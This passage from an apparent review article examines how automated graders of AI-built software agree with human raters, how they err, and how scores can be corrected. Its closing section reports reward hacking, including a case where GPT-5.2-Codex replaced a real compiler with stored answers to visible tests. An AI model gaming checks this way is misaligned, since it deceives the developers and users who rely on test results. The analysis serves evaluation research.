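| In the request, about the code | "Don't use any outside libraries" | Read the code or search it with a fixed rule |
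| In common practice | The page ignores an empty task | Use a criterion that several people or models agree on |
| In one of several readings | A finished task gets a line through it, or disappears | Accept either, or ask |
| Only in the user's mind | Whether the family will share the list | Ask |

Some benchmarks let the coding agent question a simulated client. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has 100 tasks based on real jobs worth at least $4,000 each on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The agent gets an incomplete request and can ask questions of a model that plays the client and has the full requirements. Hidden tests then check the software against the same requirements, so the benchmark can grade intentions that the request leaves out. But GPT-6 Astra derived the requirements from the original messages between client and freelancer, including some that it inferred from context, so they may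 include things the real client didn't want.

Obtaining the information isn't enough either. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), agents can also question a simulated user about a vague request. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden constraints than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored one point lower overall. The best overall rate in July 2026 was 38.2%.

A simulated client also always has an answer, whereas *RealSWE* (2026) points out that users may leave out the behavior they want because they aren't sure of it themselves. Someone who has never used a to-do page may not know whether finished tasks should disappear until they can't find one they wanted to check. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) comes closer to this situation by letting agents revise their work over several rounds. GPT-5.4 repaired 62.6% of its failed tasks in the second round and 52.6% of the remaining failures in the third. However, every round is judged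 against the same requirements document, while a real user might change the requirements after seeing the first version.

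## How closely automated graders agree with people

Any method of comparing a program with a request can give a wrong verdict. Six evaluations have measured how often this happens by comparing their verdicts with people's ratings of some of the same games, applications or test runs. Agreement varies a lot even within one study, depending on what people looked at and how many labels they could choose from.

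### People who used the software themselves

For *WebGameBench*, five people reviewed 43 games, and two of them independently tested each game. They called a game usable if they could start it, use its main controls, see the rules and score respond, and reach an ending. The researchers then ran their evaluator, a GPT-5.4 agent, at three levels of reasoning effort. It agreed with people on whether a game was usable 66.7% of the time at the lowest level, 82.1% at the middle level and 85.0% at the highest. The published scores use the highest level.

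The 85.0% agreement can't cover all 43 games, because no whole number out of 43 gives that percentage. It fits 34 out of 40, so three games probably had no valid label. Combined with the published F1 score, this suggests that people and the evaluator both rated roughly 24 games at least usable and 10 unusable, and disagreed on 6. That gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.66. A grader that accepted every game would have matched people on between 60% and 75% of them.

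When the evaluator also had to separate excellent games from merely usable ones, agreement fell to 50.0%. By the same calculation, people and the evaluator chose the same label for 10 of the 24 games that both considered at least usable. Of the other 14, people rated 12 excellent that the evaluator rated usable, and the reverse happened with two. The published rates of excellent games, the highest of which is 20.2%, are therefore probably lower than people who play the games would give.

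Some of those 12 games may have had faults that people missed. The human reviewers said that combo scoring and level progression in a game like Tetris are hard to check in a short session, whereas the evaluator can set up the situation it is testing. The paper doesn't report how often the two human testers agreed with each other. If they often differed on what counts as excellent, no evaluator could have matched both.

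In 2025, Bian and colleagues compared their testing agent, AppEvalPilot, with three professional software testers on 49 projects, all from the commercial application builder Lovable. The testers carried out the agent's test cases and marked each one as passed, failed or uncertain. They also tried every project themselves and scored it against its list of features, and a senior expert checked these scores.

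The agent's verdicts on test cases matched the testers' 92% of the time, although the paper's conclusion says "up to 87%". Its project scores correlated with people's at 0.81 when both came from test cases, and at 0.85 when both came from features. A correlation measures whether the projects that people score highly also get high scores from the agent. It isn't affected by a constant difference, so a grader that added 10 points to every project's score could still have a perfect correlation.

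On average, the agent passed 74% of the test cases and people passed 65%. This 9-point gap is about as large as it could be, since the agent and people gave different verdicts on about 8% of the tests (the extra point could come from rounding or from averaging by project). Nearly all the disagreements must therefore have been tests that the agent passed and people didn't. On features the averages were almost equal, at 0.73 and 0.74.

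Bian and colleagues also had a model score the same projects from source code alone and from appearance alone. On average, the code scores were 2.8 times as far from people's scores as AppEvalPilot's were, and the appearance scores were 3.3 times as far. This is good evidence for operating the software before grading it, even though the models are now old.

### People who saw the grader's evidence

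*EvoWeb* compared its browser evaluator, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human raters on a random sample of 300 test runs. The sample had 100 tests of new features, 100 of how a new feature works with an earlier one, and 100 repeated from earlier requests. Several research engineers rated the runs, and each run received one final human label. The raters saw the request, the test, the evaluator's screenshots and a record of its actions, but not its verdict. They opened the application for the 39 runs that the screenshots didn't settle.

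The evaluator agreed with people on 95.0% of the 261 runs they judged from screenshots and 38.5% of the 39 they inspected live. People inspected only the unclear runs live, so the 38.5% doesn't indicate what agreement would have been if they had opened every application. But the 95.0% probably overestimates how often the evaluator is right.

If the browser agent clicks just beside a working Add button on the to-do page, for example, the screenshots show an empty list. The evaluator and a person looking at those screenshots will probably both fail the page, and the study then counts their shared mistake as agreement. Somebody who opened the page and pressed Add would have found that it works. The evaluator and the person can also both wrongly pass the page, if the agent adds one task successfully and never discovers that a second task overwrites the first.

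Showing people the grader's evidence is a good way to test whether the grader interpreted it correctly, but a much weaker test of whether the grader collected the right evidence. The engineers could see the recorded actions, which must have helped, but they found navigation errors only among the 39 runs where they opened the application, and none among the other 261. If live use had overturned 12 of the verdicts that people accepted from screenshots, overall agreement would have fallen from 87.7% to 83.7%.

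The full results for the 300 runs also show which mistakes the evaluator makes:

| | Evaluator: no | Evaluator: partial | Evaluator: yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: no | 48 | 7 | 7 | 62 |
| People: partial | 5 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| People: yes | 4 | 4 | 204 | 212 |
| Total | 57 | 22 | 221 | 300 |

The evaluator gave full marks to 204 of the 212 tests that human graders passed (96%). It also gave full marks to 17 of the 88 tests that they failed or only partly passed (19%), so it was better at recognizing features that work than at catching those that don't.

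On average, the evaluator's scores were only 0.023 higher than people's on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference was larger for tests that combined a new feature with an old one. People gave those tests an average of 0.720 and tests of new features 0.775, while the evaluator gave both 0.770. Its scores therefore probably understate one of the benchmark's main findings, that agents do worse on the combined tests.

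*WebUIProof* makes a similar comparison, using the same three labels and an older grader, Qwen2.5 VL 72B. People labelled 100 samples of ordinary interfaces, apparently for each of the three models that built them, and agreement with the grader ranged from 82% to 86%. Most disagreements involved a partial result. People and the grader gave opposite verdicts on only 1 to 5 samples per 100, depending on the model. As in WebGameBench, agreement rose when the grader could do more work, from 80.0% when the browser agent was limited to 5 steps to 86.7% when it was allowed 15.

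### Repeatability and accuracy

A grader is repeatable if it gives the same score each time it is given the same evidence, and accurate if that score is right. These studies judge accuracy by comparing the grader's scores with people's judgments. Luo and colleagues measured both repeatability and accuracy for GameCraft-Bench.

In the repeatability test mentioned earlier, the judge scored the same simulation and card games ten times, and the standard deviation of its scores was at most half a point out of 100. That figure appears to be for averages over five or six games, so a single game's score would vary about twice as much, which is still very little.

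To test the accuracy of automated grading, researchers had people score replays of games that Kimi K2.6 had built. The published averages are consistent with a sample of 13 games: five card games, four racing games and four idle games, which run mostly on their own while the player buys upgrades.

| Games | People | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 18.8 | 18.5 | −0.3 |
| Racing | 17.4 | 19.8 | +2.4 |
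| Idle | 32.9 | 41.7 | +8.8 |
| All | 22.7 | 26.0 | +3.3 |

Repeating the judgement can't remove a difference like this. If a judge's scores are too high by b on average and vary with a standard deviation of s, the typical error after averaging k judgements is

error = √(b² + s²/k)

With a consistent bias (b) of 3.3 points and a spread between repeated judgements (s) of 0.5, averaging ten judgements reduces the typical error only from 3.34 points to 3.30. On idle games, the judge could give almost the same score every time and still be nearly 9 points above people's scores.

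The close match on card games is also partly luck, because the judge's differences from people nearly cancelled out in the total. It scored the mechanics of those games 2.3 points higher than people did and their functional visuals 6.1 points lower. Across all 13 games, it scored content depth 5.4 points higher and art 5.8 points higher. Those two categories make up 70% of the score, which explains most of the overall difference.

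People rated only Kimi's games, so we don't know whether the judge's scores exceed people's by the same amount for every agent. If the gap varies, it could change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by only 2.0 points on the benchmark, less than the average difference between the judge's scores and people's. Luo and colleagues describe the comparison as preliminary. People also saw the same replays as the judge, so neither could have caught faults outside the recordings.

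### A judge tuned to human scores

Shi and colleagues are unusual in also measuring how often human annotators agreed with the final human grades. For usability, which those grades score from 0 to 2, Trace2Eval's judge agreed 93.0% of the time and the annotators agreed 92.9% of the time.

"Usable" here means any grade above zero, so a program with serious defects and an excellent one can both count as usable. When the grade had to be exactly right, the judge matched or beat people on some criteria, such as architecture, but not all. Shi and colleagues accept that the judge's agreement with people still needs to improve.

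The 93.0% may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers had revised the judge's instructions to bring its grades closer to the human ones. A comparison on programs not used in those revisions would better show how the judge performs on new work.

Zero grades may also be rare. Claude Fable 5, working in Claude Code, scored 92.4% of the maximum on the benchmark. Since each grade is 0, 1 or 2, at most 7.6% of the weighted grades can be zero. On programs like these, a judge that never gave a zero would agree with the published usable-or-not verdicts at least 92.4% of the time. The programs in the human comparison may have been worse, which would make the 93.0% agreement more impressive.

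### Why the percentages can't be ranked

| Study | What people rated | Raters | What they saw | Agreement or difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WebGameBench* | 43 games | Five, with two tests per game | The running game | 85.0% on usable or not; 50.0% on three labels |
| Bian and colleagues (AppEvalPilot) | 49 projects | Three testers and a senior expert | The running project, with the agent's test cases or a feature list | 92% on test cases; correlation of 0.85 on features |
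| *EvoWeb* | 300 test runs | Several engineers, one final label per run | The agent's screenshots and actions, plus the application for 39 runs | 87.7% on three labels; kappa 0.72 |
| *WebUIProof* | 100 samples for each of three models | Not specified | Not specified | 82% to 86% on three labels |
| Luo and colleagues (GameCraft-Bench) | 13 games | Not specified | The same replays as the judge | Judge 3.3 points higher on average |
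| Shi and colleagues (Trace2Eval) | Programs graded on 11 criteria | Two, with a third settling the grades | The programs | 93.0% on usable or not; 92.9% for people |

Much of Trace2Eval's lead over EvoWeb in this table comes from having fewer labels, so the table doesn't show that Trace2Eval has the best grader. If EvoWeb's partial and full passes counted as one label, as grades of 1 and 2 do in Trace2Eval's usable-or-not figure, EvoWeb's agreement on the same 300 runs would rise from 87.7% to 92.3% with no improvement in the evaluator.

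The mix of good and bad software also affects how often graders agree by chance, so correcting for chance can reverse the order of the studies. For the interfaces that Claude Sonnet 4 built in WebUIProof, the published counts imply a kappa of about 0.78, higher than EvoWeb's 0.72, even though the raw agreement is slightly lower. The kappa is higher because WebUIProof's labels are spread more evenly across the three categories, which makes chance agreement less likely.

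Several of the samples are also too small for precise comparisons. A common way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n items is the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For WebGameBench's 34 matches out of 40, this gives a range of 71% to 93%. That range includes the raw agreement in both WebUIProof and EvoWeb. The calculation assumes that the games were a random sample of those in the benchmark, which the WebGameBench paper doesn't establish.

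AppEvalPilot's sample has 49 projects with 15 to 20 test cases each, which gives between 700 and 1,000 verdicts. The effective sample size is smaller because verdicts on the same project are related. For example, a project that doesn't load fails all its tests. All 49 projects also came from one builder, so the result may not hold for software from other agents.

### Which uses of the scores are safe

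Averages over many tests are fairly safe to use because some of the errors cancel out. EvoWeb's evaluator disagreed with people on 12% of runs, but its average score was only about 2 points out of 100 higher than theirs. The errors don't always cancel, and there were 9-point differences for AppEvalPilot's test cases and GameCraft-Bench's idle games. It seems sensible to treat an average as uncertain by several points, and by more for a single genre or type of test.

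Rankings hold up well when the gaps are large. Suppose that a grader passes a share a of the features that work and a share f of those that don't, and that both shares are the same for every model. The measured gap between two models is then

measured gap = (a − f) × true gap

In EvoWeb's sample, a is 0.96 and f is 0.19, so a true gap of 50 points between two models would appear as about 38, with the better model still ahead. The ranking could be wrong if the grader is more lenient with some models' software, because a or f would then differ between models.

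EvoWeb also regraded eight models' applications with three other judges. The average Grade, the benchmark's overall score, was 0.579 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 0.457 with Qwen3.5 397B. But each new judge reversed the order of only two or three of the 28 pairs of models, all among three models that scored within 0.015 of each other. This suggests that the ranking depends little on the choice of judge, but judges that shared a weakness would also agree. A ranking of the same models by people would be stronger evidence.

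Small gaps in usable rates don't support a ranking. In WebGameBench, six configurations had usable rates between 59.3% and 63.6%. Each was tested on about 110 games, so the choice of games gives each rate a standard error of between 4 and 5 percentage points, before counting any mistakes by the evaluator.

A single automated verdict is mainly useful for deciding what a person should check. People agreed with EvoWeb's evaluator 92% of the time when it passed a test completely and 84% of the time when it failed one completely. If each verdict has an 87.7% chance of matching people's and errors are independent, all five verdicts on a follow-up request will match only about half the time (0.877⁵ = 0.52).

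One wrong verdict can also affect the Grade, which assumes that users may leave after a poor result. If an application works perfectly through all ten requests but the evaluator wrongly fails one of the five tests after the last request, the Grade falls from 1 to 0.98. The same mistake after the second request lowers it to 0.82.

Rare faults are especially hard to measure with an automated grader. Of the EvoWeb tests that had passed once, 5.2% no longer passed fully when the evaluator reran them after a later request. But the evaluator also gave less than full marks to 3.8% of the tests that people passed, so much of the apparent damage to earlier features could be grading error.

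The evidence for automated grading is weakest for fine distinctions in quality. WebGameBench's evaluator had low agreement with people on which games were excellent, and EvoWeb's evaluator recognized only 11 of the 26 results that people considered partly successful. GameCraft-Bench's judge differed from people by more than 5 points in three of its four categories. WebGameBench recommends human review for the excellent label, and the same caution seems right for any automated grade meant to separate good software from very good software.

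## Why automated graders make mistakes, and what reduces the errors

Comparing a grader with people shows how often the grader is wrong, but usually not why. To look for the causes, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, had 17 models and a browser agent judge pairs of web pages that experts had already compared. They then gave the agent and two of the models 502 separate features to check, and sorted the mistakes.

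### Judges and experts on 654 pairs of pages

The pairs come from the public voting site WebDev Arena. Li and colleagues started with 10,501 requests, removed duplicates, vague requests and pages that didn't load, and sampled the rest. Two of the researchers, both with software engineering backgrounds, used the pages in each pair and marked one as better or called a tie. The final set has 654 pairs, including 109 ties.

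Even the experts gave the same label only 65% of the time in an initial trial on 100 pairs. Their agreement rose to about 90% in the main labelling, when they had a rubric for each request. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, which averaged about 30 yes-or-no criteria each.

The best judge, GPT-4.1, received the code and a screenshot of both pages and matched the experts' labels on 70.3% of pairs. A person making the same comparisons matched them 84.6% of the time.

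Ties account for much of GPT-4.1's error. It agreed with the experts on 455 (83.5%) of the 545 pairs with a clear winner and on 460 of all 654 pairs, so it apparently recognized only about 5 of the 109 ties. Naming a winner in a tie harms a ranking less than naming the wrong winner, because errors on ties can cancel out over many pairs.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated it with models from 2026. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test, but it uses different data. It collected 6,858 pairs of websites from July 2026, with one visitor's vote on each pair and no ties. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the vote correctly 65.6% of the time from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot of each site, and 69.1% with a recording of an agent using the sites. The recordings did not improve GPT 5.6 Luna's accuracy.

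A single visitor's vote is a noisier standard than an expert's label, so the 69.1% is not as far below GPT-4.1's 83.5% on pairs with a winner as it looks. When Li and colleagues' experts relabelled 100 of the arena's pairs, they agreed with the original voters only 77.4% of the time, even with ties left out. A judge that matched the experts perfectly would therefore have predicted only that share of those votes.

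### Literal reading, faulty tests and position bias

One rubric in the study required a row of stars for rating "Demonstration". The page had an equivalent row labelled "Presentation". The instructions told the graders to accept an equivalent feature under another name, and a person accepted it, but a language model and the browser agent both rejected it. A grader this literal would fail the to-do page if its rubric required an "Add" button and the button was labelled "Save task". Li and colleagues give several examples of this error but don't count how often it happens. GPT-4.1 recognized the equivalent feature in one case where DeepSeek-R1 and the browser agent didn't.

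Reading a test literally causes more errors when the test is too specific. Some generated rubrics named particular categories, such as "Content", when the user had only asked for categories in general. A strict grader then fails every page that uses other names. Tests can also be too vague, so nearly every page passes and the result is little help in judging which is better.

The 502 feature checks give a rough idea of how often a generated test is itself at fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up to five tests for each of 105 requests, and people tried every test on a page built for that request. In 223 cases they couldn't get the expected result, usually because a control on the page did nothing or was missing. But in about 19 cases, or 4% of all the tests, the test itself was wrong. In one, the step was to scroll through a chat, but the expected result was that the user would be logged out. Another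 involved hovering over a chart that the page didn't need to have. A grader that carried out these tests perfectly would still take points off good pages.

The order in which a judge sees two pages can also influence its verdict. When Li and colleagues swapped the order and gave no criteria, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 16.7% of pairs, almost always in favor of whichever page came second. DeepSeek-V3 leaned towards the first page. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its verdict on 10.4% of pairs but had no strong preference for either position. GPT-4.1 still changed its verdict on 14.8% of pairs when it was given a set of criteria and told to ignore the order.

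Ties were no more common among the inconsistent pairs than wins or losses, which suggests that the inconsistency doesn't arise mainly when the pages are equally good. The effect can be large if one system is always shown second. For example, if two systems were equally good and GPT-4.1 had the bias measured without criteria, the system shown second would win about 57% of the comparisons, ignoring ties.

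A common remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order the second time, and record a tie if the answers differ. In the study, this lowered agreement with the experts in five of six comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.7 points, because most of the new ties were pairs with a clear winner. Chi and colleagues also ask twice, but average the two results, which cancels out the effect of position without creating false ties. Randomizing the order does the same on average and needs only one judgement per pair.

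### Errors that build up from plan to verdict

In Li and colleagues' study, the browser agent, UI-TARS-1.5, worked alongside a planner and a summarizer. The planner turned the request into a list of checks, in this case the generated rubric. The agent tried each check on the page, and the summarizer converted the results into a score. The page with the higher score counted as better.

This process agreed with the experts on only 60.6% of pairs. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 applied the same rubrics to each page's code without opening the page and, surprisingly, did better, at 65.0% and 66.3%. Some of the gap is explained by the ability of UI-TARS-1.5, which is a different model from the other two. But operating a page also involves more steps that can go wrong.

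If 95% of the planner's checks were fair, the agent carried out 90% of them properly, and the summarizer interpreted 95% of the results correctly, only about 81% of the checks (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95) would go through without a mistake. This assumes the errors are independent. Later stages usually can't repair an earlier error. In one case, the agent overlooked a "regenerate" control that was visible in its screenshot and reported that the task was impossible. The summarizer had only that report, so the page lost the point.

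### Opposite errors on the same 502 checks

People confirmed that 279 of the 502 features worked and 223 didn't. The browser agent tried each feature on the page, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 only read the code. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Working features rejected | Broken features accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 82.4% | 70.3% | 83 of 279 (29.7%) | 42 of 223 (18.8%) |
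| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 28 of 279 (10.0%) | 97 of 223 (43.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading the code | 69.6% | 93.5% | 18 of 279 (6.5%) | 114 of 223 (51.1%) |

The browser agent and GPT-4.1 each made 125 mistakes, for an accuracy of 75.1%, but their mistakes were nearly opposite. The agent often failed to operate a feature that worked and reported the failure as a fault in the page. GPT-4.1 found code that looked relevant and counted it as working, as a judge might with `addTask` on the to-do page.

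Judges that don't run the code they grade are known to accept bad code. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes an earlier study in which smaller models often classified incorrect code as correct, while large commercial models such as GPT-4-turbo were more reliable.

Newer models have mostly stopped rejecting working features, but they still miss many broken ones. Chi and colleagues tested GPT 5.6 Sol on 412 requirements for games that users had built with an agent. The games failed 323 of these requirements, which came from users' complaints, such as a player falling through platforms. They met the other 89, which came from complaints that the agent had since resolved. When GPT 5.6 Sol could play the game and read its code, it recognized 92.1% of the met requirements and 71.1% of the failed ones. With the code alone, it recognized 91.0% of the met requirements and 63.0% of the failed ones.

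An agent of this kind therefore rejects few working features, but still misses more than a quarter of the broken ones. Some of these misses may be cautious answers of "unverifiable", which the judge was allowed to give, rather than wrong verdicts. But ordinary users had noticed all of these faults without looking for them. The smaller models in the same family did worse, with GPT 5.6 Luna recognizing 65.2% of the broken features and GPT 5.6 Terra 68.0%.

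The headline accuracy of 81.6% is the plain average of the judge's accuracy on working features and its accuracy on broken ones. Most of the 412 requirements were broken, and the judge was less accurate on those, so it labelled about 76% of all requirements correctly.

### What these error rates do to a score

As before, let a be the share of working features that a grader accepts and f the share of broken ones. If a share p of an application's features really work, its measured score is

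measured score = a × p + f × (1 − p)

The table shows this for two applications, one with 80% of its features working and the other with 60%. The figures for GPT 5.6 Sol are based on the pessimistic assumption that the judge accepted every broken feature it didn't recognize as broken.

| Grader | Application at 80% | Application at 60% | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
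| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 81% | 71% | 9 points |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, playing and reading the code | 79% | 67% | 13 points |

All three graders rank the two applications correctly, but they understate the 20-point gap between them by a third or more. GPT-4.1's score for the better application is almost exactly right, but only because its false positives and false negatives cancel out at that level of quality. Its score for the other application is 11 points too high. A team that validated this grader only on good software might conclude that it was accurate.

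The ranking is reliable only if the error rates are about the same for both applications. For example, the better application might use small icons without labels, which people understand but the browser agent often can't identify. If the agent then accepts only 55% of its working features instead of 70%, the application's measured score drops to 48%, below the worse application's 50%.

Error rates like these also make single comparisons much less reliable than averages. The rubrics in Li and colleagues' study have about 11 criteria for interactive behavior. If UI-TARS-1.5 checks 11 features on each of two pages, one where 80% work and one where 60% work, and its errors are independent, it will score the better page higher only about 70% of the time. With 100 pages from each system, the better system would almost always score higher, unless the errors were all in the same direction.

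### Hidden screens and valid alternatives

Some mistakes happen because the grader doesn't see the evidence it needs. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in existing Windows programs and used a vision-language model to judge recordings of their work. The judge agreed closely with people (kappa of 0.87 on 518 intermediate steps and 0.83 on final results). Most disagreements came from what was visible on the screen. The judge wrongly passed a step when the action seemed to succeed but another window covered the real result. It wrongly failed a step when the right state appeared briefly and then vanished, for example because the agent minimized the window.

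The same problem can affect web applications. A to-do page might confirm each new task with a message that fades after two seconds, and a judge that receives a screenshot taken after three seconds will miss it. Other results, such as a file saved in the right format, never appear on the screen.

A script can inspect the file directly, but it may reject a valid solution that its author didn't think of. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, found many such cases in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks in which scripts check the results. They built a verifier that judges whether an agent's attempt succeeded. On attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the verifier's precision was 79.2% measured against the scripts' results and 94.0% measured against human judgments. The verifier's verdicts were the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes from the scripts.

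The published figures also make it possible to estimate how many successes the scripts missed:

| Agent | Success rate by script | Success rate by people (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.9% | about 66% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22.4% | about 31% |

The scripts underrated both agents by 8 to 10 points, so the gap between them was almost the same when scored by script (34 points) as by people (35 points). The scripts were therefore good for comparing these two agents but poor for measuring their absolute scores. They might underrate an agent by more if it works in a more unusual way.

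### Judges and their own model family

A grading model may also favor work by models from its own family, perhaps because it resembles what the grader would have written. Earlier studies have reported this bias, but there is little evidence on whether it occurs when the grader operates the software it is judging.

Some researchers avoid the risk by using a judge from a different model family. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge interface improvements generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge was still lenient, with a false positive rate of 0.43. A newer judge, GPT-5.5, agreed better with people (a kappa of 0.591, against at most 0.48 for GPT-5.4), but not as well as expert annotators agreed with each other (0.724).

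A model may also be too generous to its own work. Chi and colleagues had GPT 5.6 Luna repair broken games and judge whether the repairs had succeeded. Luna's verdicts were closer to those of the stronger GPT 5.6 Sol when Luna played the games than when it only read their code. This suggests that running the software limits overconfidence. But both models come from OpenAI, so the experiment couldn't detect a bias they share.

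A better test would have human graders and judges from several model families grade the same software. If each judge rated its own family's software higher than the human graders and the other judges did, that would be good evidence of favoritism. Differences in overall strictness wouldn't matter, because a strict judge lowers every family's scores.

### Comparing pages and asking yes-or-no questions

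The largest measured improvement in *WebDevJudge* came from showing the judge both pages at once, which raised agreement with the experts by more than 8 percentage points on average compared with scoring each page separately. GPT-4.1's agreement rose from 60.9% to 70.3%. Comparing two pages only requires finding the differences that matter, without a consistent standard for what deserves a 3 or a 4 out of 5. The judges also agreed with each other on over 75% of pairs in most cases, compared with 50–65% when they scored pages separately.

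Pairwise comparison, like the arena votes, doesn't establish whether either page works. Comparing every pair among n systems also takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements per task. With 14 systems, that is 91 judgements, compared with 14 if each system is scored separately.

When each page needs its own score, yes-or-no criteria work better than marks from 1 to 5. On pairs with a clear winner, the eight judges tested both ways gained about 10 points on average, though the gain varied a lot:

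| Judge, scoring one page at a time | Marks from 1 to 5 | Yes-or-no criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% | 74.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 53.4% | 73.4% |

With yes-or-no criteria, all eight judges scored between 73% and 75%, so the choice of judge hardly mattered. The weaker judges seem to have struggled mainly with the scale. The gain may be somewhat exaggerated, because the experts used the same rubrics to settle difficult cases, which favors a judge that follows them. In pairwise comparisons, the criteria did not consistently help.

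### Giving the browser agent more steps

The increase in agreement that *WebUIProof* reported when its browser agent could take more steps is easier to interpret alongside the causes of the remaining disagreements:

| Result | Limit of 5 steps | Limit of 10 steps | Limit of 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 80.0% | 84.0% | 86.7% |
| Disagreement: agent ran out of steps | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
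| Disagreement: interaction failed | 10.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Disagreement: agent couldn't find the element | 3.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |

As *WebUIProof* raised the step limit, the agent stopped running out of steps but more often failed to find an element, so some of the longer tests probably failed for a different reason. With 15 steps, about two thirds of the remaining disagreements came from elements the agent couldn't find. Raising the limit further would therefore probably achieve little, and a better way of locating elements would help more. The whole improvement amounts to only about seven verdicts on the stated sample of 100.

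A more capable agent gives the judge better evidence too. Chi and colleagues trained judges on recordings of GPT 5.4 Mini playing games, then gave them recordings of Qwen3.5-27B playing instead. The judges' agreement with human votes fell by about 3 points.

The video in these recordings improved grading more than the agent's written record of its actions and reasoning did. A judge trained on code alone agreed with people 68.6% of the time. Adding the written record raised this only to 68.7%, while adding the video raised it to 70.2%.

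### Combining graders

Since the browser agent and GPT-4.1 make opposite mistakes, it seems sensible to combine them. *WebDevJudge* tried accepting an interactive feature if either grader accepted it. If their errors were independent, the combined recall on the 502 checks would be

1 − (1 − 0.703) × (1 − 0.900) = 0.97

The rule also combines their false positives, though, so it would accept 54% of the broken features:

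1 − (1 − 0.188) × (1 − 0.435) = 0.54

Precision would be about 69%, lower than for either grader alone. The difference between the two acceptance rates, which determines how much of a true gap appears in the scores, would be only 0.43, compared with 0.52 for the agent alone and 0.47 for GPT-4.1 alone. This rule should therefore be worse at separating good software from bad. It also can't use the agent's precision to filter out false positives, because the agent can add acceptances but never remove one.

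On pairs of pages, measured agreement with the experts rose slightly, from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3, or about eight more pairs out of 654 in each case. A gain this small could be due to chance. The result doesn't directly contradict the calculation, since it measures something else and the graders' errors probably aren't independent.

The opposite rule, accepting a feature only if both graders do, would accept 63% of the working features and 8% of the broken ones if errors were independent. The difference, 0.55, is slightly larger than with the agent alone. But the rule would reject more than a third of the working features, so the absolute scores would be far too low.

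A single grader that can choose its evidence looks more promising than a vote between two graders. Cui and colleagues' verifier starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these don't settle the question, it looks at earlier screenshots, and only then runs commands or operates the program. This lets it find a message that has since disappeared and check a file that was never on the screen.

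On Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts, the verifier's verdicts matched human verdicts 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a judge that used the same model but had only the recorded actions and the last 15 screenshots. Removing the verifier's tools for interacting with the computer lowered its accuracy against the scripts from 83.1% to 78.5%, while removing the earlier screenshots instead lowered it to 80.5%. These were tasks in existing programs, where the correct final state is often easy to check, so the gain may be smaller for newly built software.

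### Correcting scores with a few human labels

If an evaluator knows a grader's error rates, it can reverse their effect on an average score. Solving the earlier formula for p gives

p = (measured score − f) / (a − f)

For the application that UI-TARS-1.5 scored at 60%, this is (0.60 − 0.188) / (0.703 − 0.188), or 80%, the true score. The division also nearly doubles any random error in the measured score, so an uncertainty of 3 points becomes almost 6. The result is right only if a and f hold for that application, so they need to be checked separately for each coding agent.

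*Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) illustrates why one set of error rates may not be enough. The study gave a judge the same recordings of web agents' work but changed the rule for what counts as success, and the measured differences between the agents changed as well. It then corrected the comparison with human labels for 50 pairs of runs. In its usual form, this kind of correction is

corrected gap = H + β × (J_all − J_50)

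H is the average gap that people found on the 50 labelled pairs, J_50 is the judge's average gap on the same pairs, and J_all is its average gap on all the tasks. β reflects how closely the judge's gaps follow people's. Suppose people put agent A 18 points ahead on the labelled pairs, while the judge puts it 9 points ahead on those pairs and 10 points ahead on all the tasks. If β is 1, the corrected gap is 18 + (10 − 9) = 19 points. If the judge's gaps are unrelated to people's, β is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the 50 human labels.

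## Software built to satisfy the check

A grader's error rates apply to the software they were measured on. They can stop being accurate once a coding agent can run the grader while it works, or once a developer trains a model on the grader's scores. The agent or the training process then keeps whatever raises the score, including changes that don't help the user.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the sum of three terms:

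score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias covers anything the judge rewards for the wrong reason, such as length or a confident claim that the work is finished. Picking the highest-scoring of many attempts tends to raise both quality and bias. If bias is easier to raise, it may account for most of the gain in score, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combine those features. In one attempt at a C compiler, GPT-5.2-Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version compiled nothing and looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The program searching for the best version compared them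 by their visible scores, so it chose the one with the stored answers.

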